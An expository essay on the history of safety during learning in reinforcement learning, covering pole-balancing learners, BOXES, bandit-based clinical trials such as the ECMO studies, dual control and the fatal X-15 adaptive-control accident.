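# Why early reinforcement learning neglected safety during learning

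## What reinforcement learning is, and the claim that it ignored safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores later, without being shown the right answer. The modern field took shape in the early 1980s. Researchers have since used RL to train programs to beat the best human Go players, control robots, and choose what social media users see.

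Some of the trials go wrong. A program learning Go can lose a million games and waste only electricity, but a robot learning to walk can break when it falls. Yet work on keeping the learner from doing damage while it learns appeared only in the 1990s, and its name, "safe exploration", dates from the 2000s. The usual explanation is that early researchers tested their algorithms in simulators, where failures do no damage.

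### A robot that learns to walk

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues studied Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (2017). At any instant Leo is in some *state*, which a list of numbers can describe, such as the angle and speed of each joint and the lean of the trunk. An *action* is a setting of the motors, held for a fraction of a second. The body then moves into a new state and the program receives a *reward*, such as a small positive number for each centimetre of progress and a large negative one for a fall. The *policy* is the program's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning to walk means changing the policy until it earns a lot of reward.

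The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

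$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Because the return is an average, it can be high even if accidents sometimes happen. Suppose a robot with a brisk gait scores 100 on most runs, but falls in one run out of a hundred and scores −500. Its average is 94. A slow gait that never falls and always scores 90 has a lower average, so a learner that maximizes the return will choose the brisk gait despite the occasional fall.

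Leo practices in *episodes*. In each one, it starts upright and walks until it falls or time runs out. A *reset* then returns it to a starting state. With the physical robot, someone has to stand it up again, and any damage remains. A *simulator* is a program that stands in for the real system, so actions have no physical effects. Resetting the simulated robot overwrites some variables in memory, which makes it upright and intact again.

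In the thesis proposal *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Pecka (2016) points out that common RL algorithms assume, sometimes only implicitly, that the environment is ergodic or even "restartable". In an ergodic environment, the learner can reach every state from every other state, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a field robot that can drive off a ledge, because its owners cannot simply replace an expensive machine after each "deadly" action.

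Simulators also allow very long practice. Koryakovskiy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a deep neural network learned simulated tasks, including two-legged locomotion and control of a seven-jointed arm, in at most 2.5 million steps. At 30 steps a second, an assumed but reasonable rate for a walking robot, that would take about 23 hours of continuous movement. Leo's gearboxes can withstand only five minutes of learning if the robot starts without a preprogrammed controller, because the learning strategy requires large and rapidly changing torques. Five minutes is 9,000 steps at the same rate, and 2.5 million is nearly 280 times as many. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different learners on different tasks.

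### Why a learner has to take harmful actions

At the start, Leo's program has data on almost none of its possible actions. Many RL algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. If the program always took the action with the highest current estimate, it might settle on the first shuffle that earned any reward and never discover that a longer stride earns more. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

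The best-known exploration strategy is *epsilon-greedy*. On each step the learner takes the action that looks best, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration strategies, including this one, as rules of thumb. When actions are continuous, as motor torques are, designers often add random noise to the chosen action instead. According to Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, a classical RL agent gathers information by acting randomly, which conflicts with the requirement that a robot in use never violate its safety constraints.

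Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the robot acts 30 times a second, and in any position one available action in fifty would topple it. At each step, the robot then has a $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$ chance of taking a random action that makes it fall. Even if its preferred action is always the right one, its chance of getting through one minute, or 1,800 steps, without such a fall is $0.999^{1800}$, about one in six. Designers usually shrink $\varepsilon$ as learning goes on, which reduces the risk later, but most of the random actions still happen early, when the preferred actions are also poor.

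Making the penalty for falling enormous would not prevent the first falls, because the learner finds out about the penalty by falling. Before it has any such experience, its estimates cannot distinguish an untried torque that would tip the robot over from an untried torque that would improve its stride. A learner that generalises between similar states need not fall from every one of them, but it needs some falls to generalise from. Avoiding those falls requires information from outside the trials, such as a model of the robot or a controller that already works.

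Leo's designers used such a controller. The robot can learn to walk by observing a preprogrammed controller and then improving on what it observed. The theme of Koryakovskiy's doctoral thesis, *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (2018), is that prior knowledge can make learning safer but can also severely narrow the set of solutions the learner can find. For example, an engineer who rules out every risky movement in advance may also rule out a good gait.

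How the learner explores matters, as well as how much it explores. Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared several exploration methods by the return they earned, the number of falls and the fatigue of Leo's gearboxes. The fatigue comes from backlash, the slack between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, the teeth lose contact and then strike each other again. Epsilon-greedy can reverse a motor from one step to the next because each random action is independent of the one before. Noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each random value stays close to the previous one and drifts back towards zero, led to the highest return but also the most falls. A method that ties each action to the previous one drastically reduced fatigue, but the robot still fell many times.

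So there was a trade-off between the two kinds of damage, which nobody had reported before. The researchers then proposed four new methods, and one that used time-correlated noise beat epsilon-greedy on all three measures. This is encouraging because it shows that designers could have had both less damage and more reward than with epsilon-greedy, the most popular exploration rule, though the new method still causes some damage. Dawood's 2026 thesis, *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators*, still lists unsafe exploration among three fundamental barriers to RL in robotics, along with instability when rewards are rare and the large amount of interaction that learning takes.

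### Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy

Safety during learning means avoiding damage while the policy is still changing, and achieving it guarantees little about the policy that results. A robot can train under a trusted controller that catches every mistake, never fall, and still learn a policy that fails on the first slope. Another robot can fall five thousand times in training and afterwards walk for years without stumbling.

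Authors often use "safe RL" for both safety during learning and safety of the learned policy. García and Fernández define it as learning in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so work on either qualifies. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) ask for both, because people who work near the robot need assurances about the optimised policy and safety during learning avoids costly hardware failures. Koryakovskiy notes that learning or fine-tuning on the real system is in many cases more damaging than running an optimal policy.

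The difference is easy to write down. Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 on a step where the robot enters a *failure state*, a state that counts as damage or breakdown, and 0 otherwise. For the finished policy $\pi$, the relevant number is the expected total cost of an episode, $J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t c_t]$, and a designer can require it to stay below some limit $d$. For safety during learning the relevant number is

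$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t,$$

where $T$ counts every step of training and each action comes from whatever policy the learner had at that moment. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, recommended reporting this second quantity, the cost rate, alongside the reward and the cost of the final policy. They had to recommend it because the field had no agreed measure. Some researchers counted how often a learner entered a bad state over the whole of training, while others looked at plots of cost against time and preferred the curves with fewer spikes.

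Ray and colleagues also explain that a safe final policy does not make the learning process safe. A designer may find a penalty for hazards that makes the best policy a safe one, but the policies the learner tries before reaching it may still be unsafe. The penalty is also hard to set, because a penalty that is too small results in unsafe behaviour, while one that is too severe may prevent the learner from learning anything.

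"Avoiding" damage can also mean several things. Brunke and colleagues distinguish between guaranteeing that the robot never violates a constraint, guaranteeing that it satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability, and encouraging it to satisfy the constraint, for instance through a penalty. An ordinary negative reward for falling is a form of encouragement.

Training in a simulator changes which of these concerns apply to the physical robot. If all the learning happens in software and engineers then copy the fixed policy onto the robot, only the finished policy can break anything. Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes this as the training pipeline behind recent robot successes. The policy is trained in simulation or on data collected beforehand, under varied conditions to make it robust, and then transferred with no fine-tuning in the real world. Liu lists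 as drawbacks that the robot can fail in unforeseen situations and cannot improve. Koryakovskiy is more pessimistic about the transfer, because contact, friction and backlash are difficult to model exactly. A policy from the simulator therefore usually needs further learning on the physical robot, which can fall while it learns.

### The claim, and who makes it

The claim is that safety during learning went unstudied for years because researchers tested their algorithms in simulators. It has two parts, that safety was neglected and that simulators were the reason, and most authors who assert one do not assert the other.

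Several researchers have written that reinforcement learning neglected safety. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) says that most existing exploration algorithms "completely ignore safety issues", even though the physical systems it considers could break. Koryakovskiy called safety "an often neglected factor in the reinforcement learning community". A 2026 thesis by Fiorino says that traditional model-free RL algorithms, which learn without a model of the system, have no mechanism to guarantee safe behaviour during learning. None of these sources attributes the neglect to simulators. Moldovan and Abbeel also say that a large number of articles had already dealt with safe exploration. A specialist literature therefore existed by 2012, but mainstream algorithms took little from it. That literature was still small compared with what came later. Brunke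 and colleagues describe growth from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years.

Ray and colleagues come closest to making the whole claim. They write that researchers typically train RL agents mostly or entirely in simulation, "where safety concerns are minimal", and that most of the field's successes depended on simulators because they let agents try things "without meaningful consequences". They add that harmful trials are "usually not concerning" when all training happens in a simulator. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that for two decades researchers had explored RL mainly in toy environments and video games, and that safety becomes crucial once the learner controls something physical. The abstract of a talk by the computer scientist Andreas Krause, which Stojic (2020) posted as *Safe and efficient exploration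 in reinforcement learning*, similarly says that exploration is mainly a matter of computation in simulated environments but is costly and potentially dangerous in the real world.

These remarks are plausible, and simulation is clearly prominent in the field. Even the cover design of its standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), is based on the trajectories of a simulated bicycle. But the remarks are meant to motivate new algorithms and benchmarks. They describe the field as its members saw it around 2019, and Ray and colleagues are mostly looking ahead to a time when RL moves out of the simulator. A historical explanation has to show that researchers left safety out because failures in their experiments did no harm.

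There are reasons to doubt that researchers neglected safety simply because they worked in simulation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) recommends simulation as a safety measure, because the more a learner explores there, the less opportunity it has for catastrophe in the real world. A researcher who chose a simulator for that reason had not overlooked the danger. Pecka's point about restartable environments suggests a different cause, since the assumption that every mistake is reversible can be built into an algorithm's mathematics before anyone has run it. Researchers can also study damage in simulation, where falls are as easy to count as steps. Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared their exploration methods on a simulated Leo, and Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released, is a set of simulated tasks. If simulation did contribute to the neglect, it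 was because simulated damage costs nothing to repair, which gave researchers less reason to study it.

The length of the delay is also debatable, ranging from about ten to more than twenty-five years depending on which papers mark its start and end. The claim can still be tested against the historical record. If researchers neglected safety because failures in simulation had no real consequences, then those whose learners acted on real machines or real people should have worried early on about harm during learning, regardless of what their colleagues with simulators were doing.

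## Programs that learned by failing in simulation, 1959 to 1983

In 1959, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described a program that learned to play checkers. The program scored every board position and corrected each score using its difference from the score of a later position, so a position that looked good but led to a bad one lost some of its value. It played many games against a copy of itself, and losing used up only computer time. A checkers game played inside a computer is a real game, so Samuel did not need a simulator to make losing harmless.

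Learning in simulation began with BOXES, a program that Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published in 1968. It had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a short track. The state consisted of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Michie and Chambers divided each of these four numbers into ranges and called each combination of ranges a box. Each box held one setting, "left" or "right". Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, describe a learning cycle in which the program runs the cart with its current settings until it fails, then alters the settings and tries again, repeating this until the pole stays up indefinitely.

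*BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a page from the University of New South Wales, includes pseudocode that shows how the program changes its settings. Suppose a run fails at step 100, and the cart was in a certain box, set to "right", at steps 40 and 90. The run lasted 60 steps after the first visit and 10 after the second, so the program credits "right" in that box with 70 steps over two visits. It keeps a similar record for "left" and chooses the push with the better record. The program makes these changes only after a failure, so if the pole had stayed up on the first run, the program would have kept its initial settings and learned nothing.

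### The 1983 pole balancer

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, returned to the cart and pole with a learner that could improve during a run as well as after it. Their simulated cart carries a one-metre pole along a 4.8-metre track. Fifty times a second, the learner must push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, so the pole never stays upright for long by itself. A trial ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track. The simulation then puts the cart back in the middle with the pole upright, and the learner starts the next trial with what it has learned.

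As in BOXES, the learner's only information about the state is which box it is in. There are three ranges each for the cart's position, the cart's speed and the pole's angular speed, and six for the pole's angle, which makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 6 = 162$ boxes. The reward $r$ is −1 on failure and 0 on every other step, so it is the same for an upright pole as for one that leans 11 degrees. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992) describes the balancing as a by-product of avoiding the failure signal.

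Since a failure can follow hundreds of pushes, the learner has to work out which of them caused it. Barto and colleagues divided the job between two "adaptive elements", which researchers now call the critic and the actor. The critic keeps a number $v_i$ for each box $i$, which predicts the failure signals to come. If $p(t)$ is the prediction for the box that the cart occupies at step $t$, the critic computes

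$$\hat r(t) = r(t) + \gamma\, p(t) - p(t-1),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the cart moves into a box with a worse prediction, $\hat r$ is negative even though the pole is still up. This is a refinement of Samuel's comparison of successive positions.

The actor keeps a number $w_i$ for each box. It adds a small random number to $w_i$ and pushes right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative, so the random number provides the exploration. After each step both elements learn from $\hat r$:

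$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \beta\, \hat r(t)\, \bar x_i(t), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\, \hat r(t)\, e_i(t).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. The quantity $\bar x_i$ is large if the cart was in box $i$ recently and fades with time. The quantity $e_i$ fades in the same way, but is positive if the learner pushed right in that box and negative if it pushed left. A failure therefore changes the learner's later choices most in the boxes the cart visited just before it.

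Suppose all the predictions and preferences start at zero. At the first failure, $r$ is −1 and both predictions are zero, so $\hat r = -1$. The boxes on the way to the failure get negative predictions, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the pushes it made in them. Suppose one of these boxes now has a prediction of −0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. On a later trial, the cart enters it from a box with a prediction of zero, so $\hat r = 0.95 \times (-0.5) - 0 = -0.475$, and the actor is penalized while the pole is still standing. If the next push takes the cart back to a box with a prediction of zero, $\hat r$ is $+0.5$, which makes the actor more likely to repeat that push.

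The learner can therefore learn from a near miss, but only after it has failed at least once. Until the first failure, every term in $\hat r$ is zero, so neither $v$ nor $w$ changes, however long the pole stays up.

Resets also affect the equations. *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987) extended the 1983 learner and wrote its rule for $\hat r$ with separate cases for ordinary steps, failures and starting states. In a starting state, $\hat r$ is zero. Without that case, the learner would treat the reset from a fallen pole to a fresh start as the result of its last push, and might learn to let the pole fall in order to get it upright again. The rule illustrates Pecka's point that RL algorithms assume a restartable environment.

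### Why the learner heard only about failure

Designers could have used signals other than failure. Anderson points out that a designer could rank the states in any way, for instance by giving a reward of 1 whenever the pole is nearly vertical. With that reward, the learner could have gained some information without the pole falling.

The researchers left this information out because they wanted a hard problem. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto (1985), in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, reused the 1983 learner and explained that such sparse feedback makes it "genuinely difficult" to assign credit to individual pushes. They chose pole balancing because several researchers had already studied it and certain assumptions could make it quite difficult. Barto and colleagues had used the pole in 1983 to test what neuron-like units could learn, and argued that the components of an adaptive network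 face learning problems at least as difficult as this version of pole balancing. Their paper appeared in a special issue on neural and sensory information processing, as they recalled in *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture* (2020).

Anderson had a similar purpose. He wanted to understand what multilayer networks could learn, and said he was not trying to outperform other methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), he applied the same kind of learner to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in which mistakes do no damage.

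These are all reasons to want a hard learning problem, and none requires a simulator. A physical cart would have posed the same problem, only more slowly. Selfridge and colleagues also had real robots in mind. They noted that bearings wear and that a machine's dynamics change over time. They proposed giving robots an ordered set of purposes, beginning with "avoid outright failure" and only later smoothness and economy of effort. But they applied this order to the skill the robot should acquire, and did not discuss crashes during learning.

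### Failures as a measure of speed

Researchers judged these learners by how long the pole stayed up in each trial, or by how many failures came before success. Selfridge and colleagues defined success as one trial of 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes, and a typical run took about 70 trials to achieve it. They used the number of failures to judge how fast the system learned, calling it "some measure of the power and efficiency of learning". Dividing this count by the number of steps gives the cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommended in 2019 as a measure of safety.

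One of their experiments even reduced it. Selfridge and colleagues compared learning a hard task from scratch with learning an easier version first. The average numbers of failures were:

| Final task | From scratch | After easier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds the length and mass | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

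The detour did not reduce the total number of failures for the heavy pole, but it cut them by about two-thirds for the short track. Most of the rest happened on the long track, where the task was easiest. On a physical machine, this would make learning safer, since an engineer could arrange for most of the falls to happen on the most forgiving equipment. Selfridge and colleagues presented it as a way to learn faster and adapt to new requirements.

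They also added a constraint by penalizing the learner whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical, so that it had to balance the pole without using the most natural position. This penalty was one-tenth as large as the penalty for failure, and it reduced the share of time spent near vertical from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced this further, but it also made crashing into the end of the track less bad by comparison, and the learner failed more often. This is an early case of the difficulty in setting penalties that Ray and colleagues describe. The constraint concerned an arbitrary region of the state space, and the increase in crashes mattered to the researchers only as worse performance.

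Anderson's 1987 experiment shows how little a failure mattered. The 162 boxes had helped the 1983 learner a lot by fixing in advance which situations it treated separately. Anderson removed them and gave a neural network the four numbers directly, to see whether it could discover useful features. He also shifted the numbers so they were no longer centred on zero, because centred numbers would have made the task much easier.

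Anderson ran each kind of network ten times, for 500,000 steps a run. The network with two layers learned to balance the pole, and its trials averaged 120,000 steps by the end. That is 40 minutes at 50 steps a second, although Anderson says about 24 minutes, which would mean a shorter step. It failed about 8,000 times per run, more than a hundred times as often as the learner with boxes. It improved slowly for the first 5,000 trials, until it had formed helpful features. The network with one layer failed 27,000 times per run and ended with trials of about 16 steps, hardly better than the 12 steps that random pushing achieved with 40,000 failures. The successful learner failed on 1.6% of its steps, the unsuccessful one on 5.4% and random pushing on 8%. Anderson reports the 8,000 failures in one short sentence and does not discuss them as a drawback.

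### The same failures on a physical rig

If someone had built Anderson's cart and needed 30 seconds after each failure to stop it, move it back and set up the pole, the 8,000 resets in a single run of the two-layer network would have taken about 67 hours. The 500,000 steps themselves would have taken less than three hours. One run would have filled nearly nine eight-hour days. Ten runs of both networks, with 350,000 failures, would have taken about 370 working days, not counting the roughly 30 sets of parameter values that Anderson tried beforehand. With the 1983 learner and its boxes, the 70 resets would have taken 35 minutes.

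The amount of damage depends on how sturdy the rig is. If one failure in a thousand broke something, the learner with boxes would break something about once in fourteen runs, while Anderson's two-layer network would do so about eight times in every run. The true rate might be much lower, because the pole has a mass of 100 grams and a trial ends when it leans 12 degrees, so a stop could catch it before it hit anything. For this task, the main burden of failure would probably have been the labour of resetting. An experimenter with boxes could easily have done that work, but Anderson's experiment would have been impractical without a simulator or a very good automatic reset.

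Engineers also ran BOXES on hardware, apparently before 1983. Russell (2022) writes in *The BOXES Methodology* that he came across a series of papers on learning machines in 1973 and set up a team at Liverpool Polytechnic, which built a motor-driven trolley and pole. His chapter *Solving the Auto-Start Dilemma* cites a 1977 thesis by team member John Boyes, so the work was probably well under way by then. Another member, Steve Rees, spent many hours over four years trying to beat the program by hand. He was delighted when he kept the pole balanced for 10 seconds, which the program managed after about an hour of training. If no earlier run had lasted longer than that, and each reset took another 10 seconds, the program failed at least 180 times in the hour.

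The Liverpool rig is a small test of the claim that simulation caused the neglect of safety, because its failures were physical and somebody had to deal with each one. Russell's background was in the control of an experimental nuclear reactor, so he was familiar with dangerous machinery. Yet he devotes a chapter to the problem of restarting the trolley after it fails. He also remarks that BOXES may drive a system into "uncharted regions of the state space" that a conventional controller would never have had reason to enter. This suggests that working on hardware was not enough to make researchers study how to avoid failure, though the evidence is weak because dropping a pole does little harm.

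Few RL researchers seem to have known of the Liverpool work. In 1992, Jervis and Fallside ran the 1983 controller on a real pendulum and believed theirs was the first RL controller to learn on one in real time. They were wrong if BOXES counts as RL, as Sammut and Michie say it does.

A commercial client asked Sammut and Michie to control the orientation of a satellite, a machine that nobody could reset and that is "effectively dead" once it runs out of propellant. The client supplied a simulation but kept its inner workings secret. Sammut and Michie expected BOXES to take longer to learn on this simulation than it had on the pole and cart, so they instead took the form of the rules it had learned by failing with the pole and adapted them by hand. Their first version brought the satellite under control with 11.2 units of propellant, and their last needed only 1.66. The work took less than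 two days, helped by what they called "rapid cut-and-try experimentation" in the simulator.

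## Learning on real patients and real aircraft, 1933 to 1990

Long before the pole balancer of 1983, doctors and aircraft engineers were working on problems close to those of reinforcement learning, and their failures could kill people. Doctors comparing two treatments learned by trial and error on patients, and engineers let controllers adjust themselves in flight with a pilot on board.

### Thompson's rule and the bandit problem

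A conventional clinical trial randomly assigns half the patients to each treatment until the trial ends, even if one treatment begins to look much worse. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) developed a way to use small samples as they accumulate. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes the resulting rule, in which each patient's chance of receiving a treatment equals the current probability that the treatment is the best one.

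Suppose nothing is known about treatments A and B, so that every survival rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each. The first patient then has an even chance of getting either. Say the patient gets A and survives. High survival rates for A are now more plausible than low ones (the probability density of a rate $p$ becomes $2p$), and the probability that A is better rises to $\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p\,dp = 2/3$. Say the second patient nevertheless gets B, and dies. The density of B's rate $q$ becomes $2(1-q)$, and

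$$P(\text{A is better}) = \int_0^1 2(1-q)(1-q^2)\,dq = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The third patient therefore has a one-in-six chance of getting B. If every later patient gets A and survives, that chance falls to one in ten once A has two survivors and one in 66 once it has nine. It never reaches zero, so there is always a small chance of trying B again and finding that its poor result was bad luck.

Statisticians came to call this the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandits", or gambling machines. A player has a limited number of pulls on several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, treat it as the simplest RL task, with a single state that no action can change. They recommend judging a learner by its *regret*, a measure they take from a 1985 book on bandits by Berry and Fristedt:

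$$R_T = T p^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{a_t}\right].$$

Here $p^*$ is the success rate of the best treatment and $p_{a_t}$ is the success rate of the treatment that patient $t$ received. If success means survival, regret is the expected number of extra deaths compared with giving everyone the best treatment. A trial that splits 100 patients evenly between two treatments with survival rates of 80% and 20% has a regret of 30.

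Kaelbling and colleagues prefer regret to speed of learning because a program that learns as fast as possible may incur unnecessarily large penalties while learning. Bandit researchers therefore had a measure of harm during learning in the same year that Selfridge and colleagues were counting fallen poles to see how fast their program learned. But the bandit problem also assumes a kind of reset, since one patient's death does not make the next patient harder to treat. The mathematics therefore counts each failure as a loss but does not allow for a failure that ends the learning.

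### The ECMO trial

Doctors were slow to use these ideas. In 1985, 52 years after Thompson's paper, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues reported a University of Michigan trial in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* and wrote that no clinical study had used their method of allocation before. The trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns whose lungs were failing and who had at least an 80% chance of dying. In earlier use, 28 of 40 dying infants of similar weight had survived with ECMO. The doctors felt obliged to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a treatment that might save a child's life.

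The trial used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Each draw decides one infant's treatment, and the ball is then put back. If the infant survives, the statistician adds a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, the statistician adds one for the other treatment. Randomization stops once ten balls of one kind have been added.

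The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which made the odds 3 to 1 that the next infant would get ECMO. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived, and so did two more treated after the stopping point. The researchers concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival".

Critics objected that the proof rested on one control patient. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, notes that this infant was also the sickest in the trial. He adds that another hospital had reported that all 15 infants it treated with a modified form of conventional ventilation survived. The trial's design could easily produce such a lopsided result. If ECMO always succeeded and conventional treatment always failed, which is close to what the Michigan doctors expected, every patient would add an ECMO ball, and the chance of ending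 with at most one control among ten patients would be about 36%. Bartlett and colleagues said afterwards that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better. Three pairs would have cut that chance to about 13%, but with roughly one more expected death.

The way the doctors obtained consent was also disputed. They asked for it only after the draw, and only from parents whose child had drawn ECMO, so nobody asked the parents of the control patient. The doctors wanted to spare distraught families a confusing choice.

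Ware and colleagues in Boston thought the evidence too thin to justify routine use of ECMO, so they ran a second trial with a different safeguard. They assigned infants at random in balanced blocks until four had died in either group, then gave all later infants the other treatment. The trial would also end at a fourth death in the other group, so at most eight infants could die. In the notation used earlier, this was a fixed limit on $\sum_t c_t$. Ware also calculated how the choice of limit affected the chance of detecting a benefit. If ECMO raised survival from 20% to 80%, a limit of three deaths per group gave a 55% chance of detecting the improvement, four gave 77% and five gave 84%.

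Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, while all nine on ECMO survived. Of the next 20, who all received ECMO, 19 survived. The difference in survival was statistically significant, but conventional treatment had saved 60%, three times the rate the designers had assumed. Some of Ware's colleagues thought randomization should have continued after the fourth death, while others thought the older data had already made it wrong to withhold ECMO from anyone.

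A British trial in the 1990s went back to equal allocation, with 93 infants in the ECMO group and 92 in the other. Of the 185 infants, 82 died. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) estimates from 10,000 simulated trials that a newer adaptive rule would have reduced the deaths to about 74. ECMO proved effective. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review of four trials in which 77% of newborns survived with it and 44% without.

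The Michigan trial reached the right conclusion about ECMO, but according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the controversy over it was the main reason doctors made little use of response-adaptive methods for the following 20 years, even though these methods were meant to protect patients. Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, still describe them as controversial. Because real patients were at risk, doctors thought about harm during learning, but they relied mostly on older protections such as consent, ethics boards and stopping rules, and the learning algorithm itself stayed simple.

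### Dual control

Engineers faced the same conflict between acting well and learning. *Adaptive control* is the design of controllers that adjust themselves while they run, because the machine changes or its properties are not known exactly. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that such a controller's actions both steer the machine and produce the data from which the controller learns how the machine responds. He called this *dual control*.

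Suppose an input $u$ produces an output $bu$ plus some noise, and the target output is 1. The controller estimates $b$ as 1, with a variance of 1. If it treated this estimate as exact, it would choose $u = 1$. But the expected squared error, apart from the noise, is $(u-1)^2 + u^2$, which is smallest at $u = 0.5$. This cautious input halves the expected error, from 1 to 0.5, but it reveals less about $b$. If the noise also has a variance of 1 and the uncertainty is Gaussian, the variance of $b$ after one step is 0.8 with $u = 0.5$ and 0.5 with $u = 1$. A controller that is always cautious may keep too poor an estimate of $b$ to act well. A controller that takes account of future steps will sometimes choose a larger input than the cautious one, which engineers call probing.

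In principle, dynamic programming can find the best mixture of control and probing by working backwards through every state of information the controller might reach. The number of these states grows so quickly that exact solutions are feasible only for very small problems, so practical designs had to use approximations. Feldbaum's theory also minimizes an average cost, which can make a controller more cautious under uncertainty but doesn't rule out any particular disaster.

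### The X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that reached Mach 6.7 and the edge of space. The third of the three aircraft had a self-adjusting flight control system, the MH-96. Its *gain* determined how strongly the tail surfaces moved to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The gain needs to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but a high gain in dense air makes the aircraft overcorrect and oscillate.

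NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller found the right gain. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a preset size. This kept the gain as high as possible without measuring the air or knowing the aircraft's aerodynamics in detail. The controller therefore found the limit of safe operation by pushing against it throughout the flight.

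As a precaution, the engineers tried the concept on an F-101 jet and connected the actual hardware to a simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's controls, which exposed several faults before the first flight in December 1961. They also set upper and lower limits on the gain, and the aircraft still handled acceptably at the lower one. The system flew 65 times, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain version for flights out of the atmosphere. On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces and the pitch corrections had used up all their available movement.

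On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Milton Thompson and Welsh, reconstructs what followed. The gain changer reduced the gain in response to the noise, as it would have for an oscillation. Near the top of the climb, the aircraft depended on small control rockets that switched off automatically when the gain fell below 60% of its maximum. There was no light to show the pilot, Michael Adams, that they were off. Adams changed to manual rockets, apparently misread an instrument, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. At about 240,000 feet it went into a spin.

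The X-15 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet with its adaptive control system's gain at maximum. Large commands and fast rotation had masked the small oscillation that should have caused the system to reduce the gain. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, and Adams could no longer control pitch or roll effectively. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

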